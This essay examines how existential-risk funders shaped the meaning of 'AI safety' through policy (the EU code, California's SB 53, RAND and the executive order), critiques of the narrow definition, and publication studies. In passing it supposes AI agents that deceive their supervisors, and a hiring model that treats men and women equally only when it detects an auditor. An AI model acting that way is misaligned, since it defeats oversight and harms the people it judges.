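The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models are among the most capable and pose "systemic risk". The risk must be specific to the models' high-impact capabilities and able to spread at scale. It can include significant effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Discrimination can violate fundamental rights, and the Act's preamble mentions harmful bias among the possible risks.

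The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, turns this definition into a procedure. Companies that sign its safety chapter must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights.

The independent experts who drafted the code put large-scale discrimination on the main list of risks in their first version, in November 2024. By the third version, in March 2025, they had moved it to a secondary list of risks for companies to consider. Civil society groups objected, as did members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act. They argued that the drafters were making a legal requirement optional.

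The drafters also had a legal argument, because a systemic risk must be specific to highly capable models and much discrimination comes from fairly simple software. The Act deals with hiring systems separately, as a high-risk use. But people increasingly ask general-purpose chatbots to compare job applicants, and one popular model could repeat the same prejudice for thousands of employers. Under the final code, the company that made such a model must assess whether the model helps people build weapons, but the company has considerable discretion over whether discrimination is a systemic risk that it must also assess.

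California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Large developers must publish how they assess and reduce these risks.

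California's threshold of fifty deaths is much lower than Open Philanthropy's, which requires harm that could set back civilisation. But the Californian definition has other conditions that narrow it. Suppose a medical chatbot recommends wrong doses and 200 patients die in 80 hospitals over a year. That is four times the threshold, but the deaths probably do not count as a single incident, and careless medical advice is not among the listed kinds of conduct. Or suppose a hiring model wrongly rejects 100,000 people, who each lose $20,000 in wages. The total is $2 billion, but lost wages are not property damage and the model has not stolen anything.

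California addresses the second case through its civil rights rules, which have explicitly applied to automated hiring decisions since October 2025. The legislature used "catastrophic" to limit the scope of one statute, and a rejected applicant can still rely on another.

### The international reports and India

The *International AI Safety Report* fulfils a promise made at Bletchley to summarise the science for governments. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and the British institute houses its secretariat. The first full edition, published in January 2025, places its section on bias under "malfunctions", next to unreliable systems and loss of control. It sorts harms by cause, as Amodei and colleagues had done in 2016, but clearly includes discrimination among the failures that safety researchers should study.

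In the 2026 edition, Bengio and his co-authors concentrated on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI's abilities and no longer gave bias its own section. The secretariat's host had dropped the subject a year earlier, which may have influenced the decision. But the new focus would also explain the change, since discrimination by software is an old problem. The report still has a section on the labour market, which an existential-risk funder would have been more likely to cut.

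India, which also signed the Bletchley Declaration, has kept present harms at the centre of its policy. In its AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025, the government lists bias and discrimination as a risk category alongside malicious use and loss of control. It also wants to assess risk using evidence of actual harm in India. That favours the study of existing systems over future catastrophes, because existing systems leave records, such as a lender's past decisions. India's AI programme already funds tools to reduce bias under the heading "Safe and Trusted AI".

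The table compares these official definitions by what limits their scope and how they treat discrimination.

| Document or body | Main limit on scope | Bias and discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | The agenda covers frontier models | Named as urgent, but left to existing efforts |
| UK AI Safety Institute (2023) | The most advanced AI | One of the subjects for testing |
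| UK AI Security Institute (2025) | Serious risks with security implications | Excluded, and handled by other programmes |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (2025) | National security and "demonstrable risks" | Not mentioned |
| EU Code of Practice (2025) | Systemic risks of the most capable models | Possible, but not among the four compulsory risks |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Casualties or damage in one incident, and listed conduct | Outside the definition |
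| India's guidelines (2025) | No threshold of catastrophe | A category of risk in its own right |

### Funded staff in Washington

Critics have suggested that existential-risk funders influenced American policy by paying people who worked on it. The main evidence comes from articles that Politico published in late 2023. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarises the October article, which reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were leading work on AI legislation with the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, each had a fellow. Senator Richard Blumenthal also had one, who had come directly from OpenAI. Others worked for the departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security.

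The arrangement was legal under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets a nonprofit cover the salary of someone who works temporarily for the government. Lazzaro calls the influence covert, which seems too strong, since the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places such fellows with Open Philanthropy's support, lists them publicly. But the access may outlast the grants. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a favourable charity evaluation, reports that every fellow who had finished the programme stayed in policy or public service.

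A fellow can suggest which experts a senator should meet or what to ask at a hearing. Critics quoted by Politico feared that the fellows would use this influence to steer Congress towards long-term risks and away from rules that would restrain companies sooner. The senators' output shows no obvious shift of this kind. In May 2024, Schumer, Heinrich, Rounds and Young published a plan for AI policy that covered jobs, elections, privacy and bias as well as long-term risks. Many campaigners thought it weak on regulation, but it did not confine AI safety to catastrophes. Comparing offices with and without fellows would test the fellows' influence better than listing who worked where.

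Staff at the think tank RAND reportedly gave the White House "substantial" written drafts for Biden's executive order and were particularly involved in Section 4, which includes the reporting requirements. Senator Ted Cruz cites Politico's December report of this in a letter to RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). Cruz adds that the order contained all six policies a senior RAND official had recommended to Congress the month before.

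RAND described its contribution more modestly, as initial recommendations for some provisions. Its spokesman Jeffrey Hiday said that RAND exists to do research and share it, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023). RAND has denied that Matheny had any role in writing the order. Matheny told colleagues in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed" an executive action due the following week, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Both sides agree that RAND contributed, but they disagree about how much it wrote.

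This is stronger evidence than the list of fellows, because Section 4 is the part of the order whose scope was closest to that of the existential-risk funders. But none of these accounts compares the White House's text before and after RAND's drafts, so it is unclear whether RAND suggested the limit to serious security risks or officials had already chosen it. The rest of the order still addressed discrimination, despite RAND's involvement.

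It is hard to judge the money's influence from its timing. Cruz says that Open Philanthropy gave RAND $16 million in 2023 for work on AI risks. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation* records $10.5 million, presumably part of that sum, in October 2023, the month Biden signed the order. Matheny could spend this money as he liked, and used it for a policy training programme, RAND's graduate school and a centre for research on China, among other things. It probably came too late to pay for much of the work of drafting the order, although RAND may have expected it.

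Cruz attacked NIST's "woke AI 'safety' standards" and accused RAND of helping the government to censor people, not of defining safety too narrowly. One of his examples was a 2024 RAND paper on AI and misinformation that suggested requirements for basic content moderation. He also wrongly called Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of AI companies. Most of its money came from Moskovitz and Tuna, although Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. The misinformation paper counts against the view that Open Philanthropy's money made its recipients ignore present harms, because RAND was studying one of those harms.

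Matheny worked in the White House before he joined RAND. According to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), he hired Benjamin Buchanan there from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which Matheny had founded and which received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021. Georgetown continued to pay Buchanan's salary, but the federal government reimbursed it, so unlike the fellows, he was not being paid by Open Philanthropy to work in government. Buchanan is best known for his part in restricting exports of advanced chips to China, a policy that depends little on how anyone defines AI safety.

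Buchanan replied that he had followed all legal and ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. The Examiner adds that such ties do not prove that donors dictated anyone's views, because donors often choose people who already agree with them. Even then, a donor's money can bring more people with those views into government policymaking.

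## What are the objections to the boundary?

By 2025 the narrow usage of "AI safety" had reached legislatures and government laboratories as well as grant calls, so it mattered to many people who would never apply for a grant. Some critics think the field should not be defined by catastrophe. Others ask why a few donors should have so much say over the definition, whether talk of extinction draws attention away from other harms, or whether it makes sense to separate present problems from future ones.

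### A field defined by harm

The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) propose the broadest alternative in *What Is AI Safety?* By their definition, a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and use of AI systems. Both a bias audit and a study of deceptive superintelligence would qualify.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini think many safety researchers would accept this definition if asked. But people may not use a word the way they define it, and researchers often treat work on bias, misinformation or privacy as marginal to AI safety.

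Harding and Kirk-Giannini judge a definition of AI safety by whether it explains why the research that everybody already calls AI safety belongs together, and whether it helps people reduce harm. They argue that a definition limited to future catastrophes fails to explain much of the field's central research, which consists of experiments on existing models. For example, a language model produces hate speech and bomb-making instructions for the same reason, which is that it learned from text containing both. Researchers who study only the bomb-making instructions may miss this shared cause.

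Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare how well three imaginary research communities would reduce harm. The first ranks projects purely by how much harm they are likely to prevent, the second considers only future catastrophes, and the third considers only projects that use engineering methods. The first community can choose any project open to the other two, and many more, so Harding and Kirk-Giannini expect it to prevent the most harm.

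A funder could object that a category covering every harm doesn't help it decide what to fund. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer that research on catastrophes would still come first if it prevented the most harm, but no longer automatically. They suspect it wouldn't come first. Their definition doesn't depend on that suspicion, because whether research belongs in the category is a separate question from whether to fund it. A cancer charity can turn down research on hay fever without denying that it is medical research.

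The comparison of the three communities is less convincing, because it assumes that the first community can judge every project on its merits, which a foundation with four grant evaluators cannot do. Open Philanthropy doubted its ability to judge conceptual work even within its chosen subject. A funder with limited expertise may well do more good by specialising, but it can do so under a heading such as "catastrophic risks from AI" and leave the name "AI safety" for the broader field.

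Funders also worry about relabelling. If any reduction in harm counts as AI safety, a car company could claim that ordinary work on better brakes for its driverless cars belongs to the field. A narrow definition has a similar problem. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that two papers could report much the same experiments on a current model, and only the one that mentions future systems would count as AI safety. Researchers who already accept the narrow definition are the most likely to mention them. Relabelling therefore gives reviewers a reason to look closely at what a project will do, but little reason to prefer one definition to the other.

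Some people reject the broad definition because they dislike what it would include. Mike Solana, a vice president at the investment firm Founders Fund, called it a "purposeful confusion of terms" in Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*. He contrasted the survival of civilisation with whether an image generator shows enough women in headscarves when a user asks for a picture of a car mechanic. These problems differ in scale, but that does not settle whether both belong under AI safety. Fire safety, for example, includes both smoking toasters and burning tower blocks. Solana would also have found a medical chatbot that recommends fatal doses harder to dismiss than the image generator.

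He may have had a better point about politics. He said the confusion benefited people "obsessed with the DEI stuff" (diversity, equity and inclusion), and Senator Ted Cruz attacked "woke" safety standards the same year. If bias and bioweapons share a label, a politician who dislikes research on bias may cut both. Some researchers therefore have a practical reason to want separate names, although this would not help those who study bias.

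Some people who work on present harms don't want the "AI safety" label either. During the Bletchley summit, US vice president Kamala Harris called for attention to "the full spectrum of AI risk", including threats to individuals and communities. In *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, Chen (2023) noted that many people applauded her for mentioning current harms, but he was uneasy that the speech still tied policy to the idea of "safe AI". Data & Society, where Chen is policy director, nevertheless used the label itself when it advised NIST a few months later.

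Harding and Kirk-Giannini's own account partly supports this unease. They say that questions about power, legitimacy and justice often fall outside AI safety even on their broad definition, because they are not mainly about reducing harm. Suppose a bank's software rejects a woman's loan application, and a researcher designs a way for her to find out why and challenge the decision. Her challenge may succeed without making the software any less likely to reject the next applicant. A funder who adopted the broad definition might therefore fund a bias audit but not this project.

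The objection to the definition succeeds against anyone who claims that work on bias or misinformation is not AI safety, but it is much weaker against a funder who says only that it will not pay for such work.

### What went wrong in practice

Researchers can also try to define safety by studying accidents. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) looked for real failures that fitted three of the five problems in the 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues. They found that each case fitted, but that the technical description left out much of what had gone wrong.

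Their example of unsafe exploration, or damage done while a system learns, comes from Uber. The company was collecting data on public roads for its self-driving software when one of its test cars killed a woman in Arizona. The software had failed to identify her as she crossed the road outside a crosswalk, and the human operator was distracted by a phone. Uber's managers could check their operators' behaviour on recordings, but rarely did. Federal investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". Better software might have saved the woman's life, but closer supervision of the operators might have done so too.

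Another objection concerns side effects. When Netflix ran a public contest to improve its film recommendations, for example, subscribers sued over the exposure of their private records. Amodei and colleagues were concerned with unintended harm, but Raji and Dobbe argue that companies sometimes knowingly pursue goals that will hurt other people. They add that harm can begin before a system makes any decisions, as when workers label violent images for very little pay.

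Raji and Dobbe's last case is a cancer adviser built with IBM's Watson, on which a Texas hospital spent $62 million over five years. Privacy laws prevented the developers from using patients' records, so the system relied on medical guidelines and journal articles. Raji and Dobbe describe a new drug that led doctors to revise their lung cancer guidelines after a trial with only four lung cancer patients. A system that needs many examples would not change its advice because of four patients. The example illustrates this weakness well but cannot explain why the hospital abandoned the project, because the drug dates from 2018 and the hospital had stopped working with IBM by 2017.

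Raji and Dobbe conclude that researchers should test their lists of safety problems against real cases, and that people affected by a system should help decide what counts as safe. Wang's *Contesting AI Safety* (2024) finds a similar approach in the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which treated independent audits and protection from discrimination as part of safety. Wang traces this broad sense of "safety" to conventional safety science, so it did not originate with people who felt left out by the existential-risk funders.

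Those funders can reply that past accidents are a poor guide to a failure that nobody could learn from afterwards. Raji and Dobbe also chose each of their three cases to match a problem on the list, so the cases cannot show how often organisations rather than software are to blame.

But much of Raji and Dobbe's argument also applies to catastrophic risk. A company might install an excellent detector for deceptive AI agents and then employ nobody to read its alerts, which would repeat Uber's mistake with more at stake. Open Philanthropy's 2025 technical call would have funded the detector. Its governance call, which covered policies for AI companies, was a more natural fit for studying whether anyone reads the alerts. Their argument gives a funder who cares only about catastrophes a good reason to bring technical and governance research closer together, but no particular reason to fund research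 on smaller harms.

Dobbe's *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) has since made a similar complaint about the International AI Safety Report. Harding and Kirk-Giannini agree that technical work is not enough, but they would not define the field as a branch of safety engineering. That definition would exclude philosophical arguments about whether intelligent machines would seek power, which most people in the field regard as central. The critics therefore don't agree on a definition to replace the funders'.

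### Who gets to decide

In 2023 the British government put £100 million into a taskforce on the most capable AI models and began to plan the Bletchley summit. That year the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, who had led the work on the Blueprint, published *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023) in *Science*. They argued that governments and companies were already setting research priorities, that the prevailing technical agenda was inadequate, and that only a sociotechnical approach could limit either current or potential dangers.

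The computer scientist Timnit Gebru had been much blunter in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'* (2022), published in Wired shortly after the collapse of FTX, whose founder had been one of effective altruism's largest donors. She described the movement as an overwhelmingly white and male group, based largely in Oxford and Silicon Valley, that had gained "alarming levels of influence". She also accused it of driving the research agenda in AI and creating a race to build harmful systems in the name of safety.

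Her two charges need different evidence, because the first is about who has influence and the second is about what that influence did. The second has some basis, since Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and Dustin Moskovitz invested in Anthropic. But showing that safety donors created the race would require evidence that the companies could not have raised the money elsewhere, and OpenAI received $1 billion from Microsoft two years after Open Philanthropy's grant.

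*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska, Ahlawat and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed study of how the influence works. It treats AI safety in the narrow sense as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. The study is a qualitative analysis of four places where members of the community meet, recruit and persuade one another: web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions.

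Ahmed and colleagues illustrate the process with an imaginary computer science student who wants to think about the ethics of her work. She joins a student group, reads Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and follows online debates about the future of humanity. She then takes a job building language models and spends her evenings reading forum posts about how to make them safer. Nobody has to tell her that bias is unimportant, because so many of the people she meets are working on something else. Ahmed and colleagues argue that the community's members have spread through companies, universities and policy organisations, and that money from the FTX Future Fund helped expand its reach in 2022.

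This is a plausible account of how a field comes to share assumptions, but it also fits many other fields. Economists, too, recruit students, award prizes and circulate drafts among friends. Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine other communities in depth, so they cannot show that this one is more closed than, say, the researchers who attend the main fairness conference.

There are other signs that the community is unusually self-contained. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* says that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual community, leaving behind academia's drawbacks but perhaps also some of its strengths. Outside reviewers at a journal may be slow and irritable, but they sometimes notice an assumption that everyone in a field shares. Holden Karnofsky worried about an "echo chamber" as early as 2016.

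Donors can answer the question of authority by saying that they may spend their own money on the causes they choose, and that people who prefer other causes can go to other donors. Several of the critics have done so. Humanity AI's 2026 grantees include the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded, and the AI Now Institute, where Raji and Dobbe worked when they wrote their paper.

Donors' right to choose their causes is a good answer to objections about how they spend their money. It is a much weaker answer once a government asks for advice on what AI safety means, because that right does not extend to public policy. It also doesn't help if a field depends too heavily on one source of money. A researcher whose good idea falls into one of Coefficient Giving's admitted blind spots may find no other funder, even if she shares the organization's fear of extinction.

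The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which focuses on existential risk, has let people from outside its usual circle make some of its grant decisions. Two of its Fairness Track assessors in 2025, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Bálint Gyevnár, want safety and ethics researchers to work more closely together. The track is small, but controlling even a small budget gives assessors more influence than being consulted would.

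The critics have been less clear about who should decide instead. Stanford Ethics in Society's summary of a workshop that Lazar helped organise calls community advocacy groups a "notable omission" from much work on AI safety, but says questions remain about their exact role. A tenants' group may know better than any engineer how screening software treats its members, but may be no better than the donors at comparing that harm with a small chance of disaster. The objection to the funders' authority succeeds where their views have shaped public decisions, but it gives little guidance on how a private donor should choose between grants.

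### The distraction claim

Many critics have argued that warnings about extinction distract people from the harms AI is already causing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this claim in three online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain.

Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to read news headlines that presented AI as a threat to humanity's survival, headlines about immediate problems such as discrimination or misinformation, or headlines about AI's benefits. The participants then said how concerned they were about different risks. Because the assignment was random, any consistent difference between the groups' answers should come from the headlines. If the distraction claim were true, people who had just read about extinction would have expressed less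 concern about bias or misinformation than the others.

The extinction headlines made people more worried about catastrophe without reducing their worry about immediate harms. In all three experiments, participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe. Hoes, a political scientist at the University of Zurich, said in the university's announcement that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" at the expense of attention to present ones.

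A post on the forum LessWrong, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, goes further and says that the distraction claim "simply is not true". It suggests that worries about AI are usually like printers and ink, which economists call complements because people who buy more of one tend to buy more of the other. The post also points out that Hoes had described existential risk as "sci-fi doom" when she announced the result. This makes the finding more credible, since she was evidently not trying to defend the people who worry about that risk.

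With so many participants, the experiments are strong evidence against one version of the claim, that reading about extinction makes people care less about discrimination. But they tested the effect of a few headlines, not years of news coverage. Participants also didn't have to choose between the two concerns, since a person can tell a survey that she is very worried about both bias and extinction.

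Politicians and funders do face that choice. Suppose a parliamentary committee holds ten hearings a year on technology and normally devotes six of them to discrimination and privacy. If it holds five on loss of control, at most five remain for everything else. The Bletchley Declaration expressed equal concern about both kinds of risk but contained new plans only for frontier risks.

Even then, the effect depends on where the time or money would otherwise have gone. If public alarm about AI persuades the committee to hold 20 hearings on technology instead of ten, it could spend eight on loss of control and still have 12 for other topics. Similarly, a donor who gives $10 million to alignment takes money from fairness researchers only if they would otherwise have received it, and not if it would have gone to malaria. Open Philanthropy chose AI from a list of causes that included global health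 and farm animals, so its AI money may otherwise have gone to causes like malaria rather than to fairness research. The effect of its grants on researchers' time is harder to judge, since a student who writes a thesis on deceptive agents might otherwise have written one on biased lending.

An experiment on public opinion could not have detected distraction in funding or policy, but that doesn't show that such distraction has happened. Critics who still claim it has should name the budget, the hearing or the researchers that moved from one subject to the other.

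### Near term and long term

People inside the field have also criticized the near-term and long-term labels. In 2019, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge argued in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that it was a mistake to divide the debate about AI into near-term and long-term camps, and that the connections between the two deserved more attention. Ó hÉigeartaigh was then running a centre for the study of existential risk.

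Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone criticized the division in a 2020 conference paper, arguing that people who call a problem "long-term" may mean any of four things: it involves AI much more capable than today's, its effects lie far in the future, it is uncertain, or it is very large. These features often occur together, but a problem can have one without the others. The table checks three invented cases for each feature.

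| Case | Capability | Timing of effects | Certainty | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hiring model rejects qualified women | Existing | Immediate | Well documented | Many individuals |
| A government uses face recognition to crush all opposition | Existing | Could last for generations | Partly documented | A country, or more |
| An AI agent deceives its supervisors and takes control | Far beyond today's | Unknown, perhaps permanent | Speculative | Everyone |

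The hiring model is near-term on all four dimensions, and the deceptive agent is long-term on most of them. The face-recognition case uses near-term technology but could have long-term effects, so a funder who sorts proposals by those labels will have trouble placing it. Prunkl and Whittlestone wanted researchers to say which of the four dimensions they meant. A funder could do the same, since an applicant learns much more from "we pay only for work on very large harms" than from "we pay for long-term work".

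Other writers have looked for subjects that the two groups could study together. *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* cites Prunkl and Whittlestone on past conflict between the groups, but finds considerable overlap in what both groups hope AI will achieve. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared papers from the two fields and found several shared concerns, including unreliable benchmarks, weak governance, and AI systems that nobody can explain.

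Ethics and safety researchers often want different things from the same research. According to Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, ethics researchers value explanations of an AI system's behaviour as a way to hold someone accountable after it has failed, while safety researchers want to prevent the failure. Their methods also differ. Ethics researchers often involve the people a system affects, which safety researchers almost never do. Safety researchers monitor the written reasoning that some models produce before they answer, and the ethics papers contained no such work.

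Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend that the two groups start with problems both already recognise. They do not think the groups need to merge or settle their moral differences. They are more critical of "compartmentalized coexistence", in which each side politely leaves the other to its own subject. That term fairly describes how some existential-risk funders now deal with present harms, through Coefficient's global health call or the Survival and Flourishing Fund's Fairness Track.

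Separate grant categories can keep researchers from working together on problems that concern both fields. A hiring model might treat men and women equally when it detects that an auditor is testing it, and favour men the rest of the time. An auditor who trusts the test will miss the discrimination. Alignment researchers could probably help, because one of their main worries is systems that behave well only when observed, but they may never hear about a case that a fairness funder is paying for. The case would also help their own research, because the company's hiring records would give them better evidence of deception than most laboratory experiments can.

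Existential-risk funders can accept much of this argument without changing their priorities, because they already pay for research on existing models and now judge work mainly by scale. A funder with a limited budget has to draw a line somewhere, even though harms may well form a continuum from a biased loan decision to the end of civilisation. Governments similarly set speed limits even though driving doesn't suddenly become dangerous at any particular speed.

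Some of the worst possible AI failures may also have no smaller version to study. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think that many catastrophic risks, such as AI undermining democracy, are "scaled up" forms of familiar social harms. This is persuasive for propaganda and surveillance, but less so for a system that outwits everyone responsible for controlling it, since a loan-scoring program makes no attempt to evade control. Researchers who expect that kind of failure have a reason to study it separately, although they too have to experiment on existing models.

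Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh ask whether a single framework could place today's biased software and a future loss of control on one scale, measured by how much power and control people lose, but they leave the question open. A job applicant rejected by biased software and a humanity ruled by machines have both lost some control over their lives, but anyone using such a scale would still have to decide how many rejected applicants are as bad as a small chance of machine rule. Karnofsky faced the same comparison in 2016.

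## Did the money draw the boundary or follow it?

Critics blame existential-risk funders for the narrow meaning of AI safety, and the funders hoped their grants would build a field. But grants and definitions can match even if neither caused the other. A funder looks for people who already share its view of the problem, and those people might use the term the same way without its money. It is hard to know what they would have done if nobody had paid them.

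### Three tests

If the grants created the boundary, researchers should have changed topics after calls for proposals. Work that funders turned down should have disappeared, or been renamed and moved to other funders. The narrow definition should have spread mainly among people who received the grants.

A good test of whether grants changed what researchers worked on would compare applicants who narrowly won with those who narrowly missed. Suppose a funder supports 40 proposals, and its reviewers thought the next 40 almost as good. Before applying, researchers in both groups published an average of one paper a year on advanced AI. Five years later, the winners publish four a year and the losers two. The losers' increase shows roughly what would have happened without the grants, so the grants explain two of the winners' three extra papers a year, though someone who looked only at the winners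 would credit the grants with all three.

Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for the calls described here, and outsiders cannot make one while the rejected proposals stay confidential. The closest evidence is in Open Philanthropy's 2017 review of the Future of Life Institute's first competition. About eight of the 37 winning projects were below the cut-off when Open Philanthropy decided to add its money. A year in, six of the eight had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. But the review does not report what happened to the applicants just below the new cut-off. Open Philanthropy was also unsure whether the eight depended on its money, because the institute might have funded some of them by cutting other grants.

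The careers of individual grantees are at best weak evidence that the money drew the boundary. Vincent Conitzer won a 2015 award to compare people's moral judgements with a machine's. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) lists Conitzer's research group and gives its founding date as 2022. The award may have drawn Conitzer towards AI safety, but many computer scientists who never won one also took up the subject between 2015 and 2022.

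There is more evidence about work outside the funders' categories, though it concerns whole fields rather than rejected proposals. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences. Between 2020 and 2025, safety papers rose from 34 to 1,282, or from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent of the total. Ethics papers, which include fairness research, rose from 318 to 1,213 and stayed between 5 and 7 per cent. So fairness research kept pace with AI research as a whole even though existential-risk funders left it out. It might have grown faster with their money.

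### Definitions and funding ties

The Emerging Technology Observatory belongs to a Georgetown University centre that Open Philanthropy had heavily funded, but its researchers chose a definition of AI safety that covers more than catastrophic risk, according to Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research*. This is evidence against the idea that grantees generally adopted their funder's definition. The observatory's *How we define AI safety* requires a paper to be directly related to making AI systems do their intended job "with minimal adverse side effects" in real-world conditions. A paper on unequal error rates in a hiring program could well qualify.

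Even on that definition, less than 2 per cent of AI papers from 2017 to 2022 dealt with safety, according to DailyAI's *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety* (2024). The Emerging Technology Observatory found especially fast growth in 2023, but its *Still a drop in the bucket* describes the total as small beside AI research overall. The observatory's *AI safety* ranks Carnegie Mellon first among institutions, with 646 articles between 2019 and 2024, followed by Tsinghua University with 588 and the Chinese Academy of Sciences with 494. American philanthropists probably did not pay for much of the Chinese work, but this is a guess from geography, since the table does not list funders.

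Other researchers have used the narrow definition, some with a funding tie and some without. A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, classes fairness, truthfulness and ordinary reliability separately from safety. A grant from BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that Coefficient Giving supports, helped pay for the work. Silva also uses the narrow definition, but as a critic who argues that AI companies act on it and wanted to see what it leaves out. Measuring the definition's effects in this way can still spread it.

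Organisations can also stay inside the boundary without the largest funder's support. *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reported that two prominent organisations, METR and the Center for AI Safety, were not receiving money from Open Philanthropy at the time. Both kept working on severe risks. The Center for AI Safety had money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, though, so it was independent of Open Philanthropy but not of all existential-risk funders.

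### Who paid for the safety papers

*How much of ML research is about AI safety* is the only publication study discussed here that measures funding. It covers 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine learning conferences from 2019 to 2026 and counts 2,328 of them as safety papers. A program then searched the full texts for links to a list of safety organisations and funders, and a language model checked each match.

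About 600 of the safety papers, or roughly a quarter, had a confirmed link. That count includes papers by staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, so it is not a measure of philanthropy. Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers, or about 5 per cent. The Long-Term Future Fund appears in ten and the Future of Life Institute in eight.

In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a listed organisation or funder, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026. The annual number of papers rose by 945, and papers with no known link made up about 800 (85 per cent) of that increase. If the existential-risk funders had simply paid for the field's growth, most of the new papers should have acknowledged them or come from groups they supported.

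These figures are lower bounds. The program checked only the first page and the start of the acknowledgements, and it missed an estimated 10 per cent of organisational affiliations. It could not detect a student who chose her subject because of a course Open Philanthropy paid for but later wrote her paper on a government scholarship. The study also leaves out blog posts, reports and most preprints, where much of this community's work appears.

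The early papers may have had an influence out of proportion to their number. If funders helped the first few dozen researchers decide what a safety paper looked like, hundreds of others could have followed their example without applying for a grant. Acknowledgements would then show little of the funders' effect. The post suggests a future citation study to test whether the newer, unfunded papers build on the funded ones or on older work in robustness and security.

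Silva's breakdown gives some reason to doubt that the newcomers simply copied the funders' priorities. Interpretability, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and training models to behave well account for 72 per cent of the safety papers. Of the 2,182 papers, 28 are mainly about scheming and deception, controlling untrustworthy models, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Open Philanthropy cared most about these severe failures, but existential-risk researchers are also most likely to publish their work on them elsewhere. Interpretability and red-teaming are useful both to those researchers and to companies that want a product to work.

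Silva and the LessWrong post report similar growth, but they don't confirm each other as strongly as two separate studies normally would, because their samples overlap and both used DeepSeek models to read titles and abstracts. Silva attributes the rise of AI safety partly to "monetary influence" but has no data on grants.

### Ordinary technical problems

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed research that mostly fell outside the funders' boundary. They searched two databases of academic publications up to November 2023, followed references from 11 influential papers, read the results, and kept the 383 papers whose stated motivation included a need for safe AI. They sorted these by the kind of risk each addressed.

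The largest of the eight groups dealt with noise and outliers, such as mislabelled training pictures that can make an image classifier learn badly. The smallest was about undesirable behaviour, such as a machine resisting correction, and included the few papers that discussed existential risk directly. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety continues a long tradition of making aircraft, medicines and other technologies safe.

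Their method partly determined that result. They searched for words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", so the sample could include a statistician's paper on making a classifier more robust even if she had never called her work AI safety. They did not review forums such as LessWrong, where people worried about extinction publish a great deal. The review shows that plenty of academics worked on safety in a broad sense while funders were promoting a narrow one, but not which sense the academics preferred.

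Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh have no funding data, so they cannot show whether the money drew the boundary or followed it. The number of papers in their sample grows from 2016, the year after the Future of Life Institute's first awards, but they attribute the growth partly to the spread of deep learning, which happened at the same time.

### Two groups of co-authors

If the boundary divides people as well as topics, safety and ethics researchers should rarely write papers together. Roytburg and Miller (2025) tested this in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They searched 102,329 papers published at 12 conferences since 2020 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to remove irrelevant matches. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 people. They then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 people with at least two papers.

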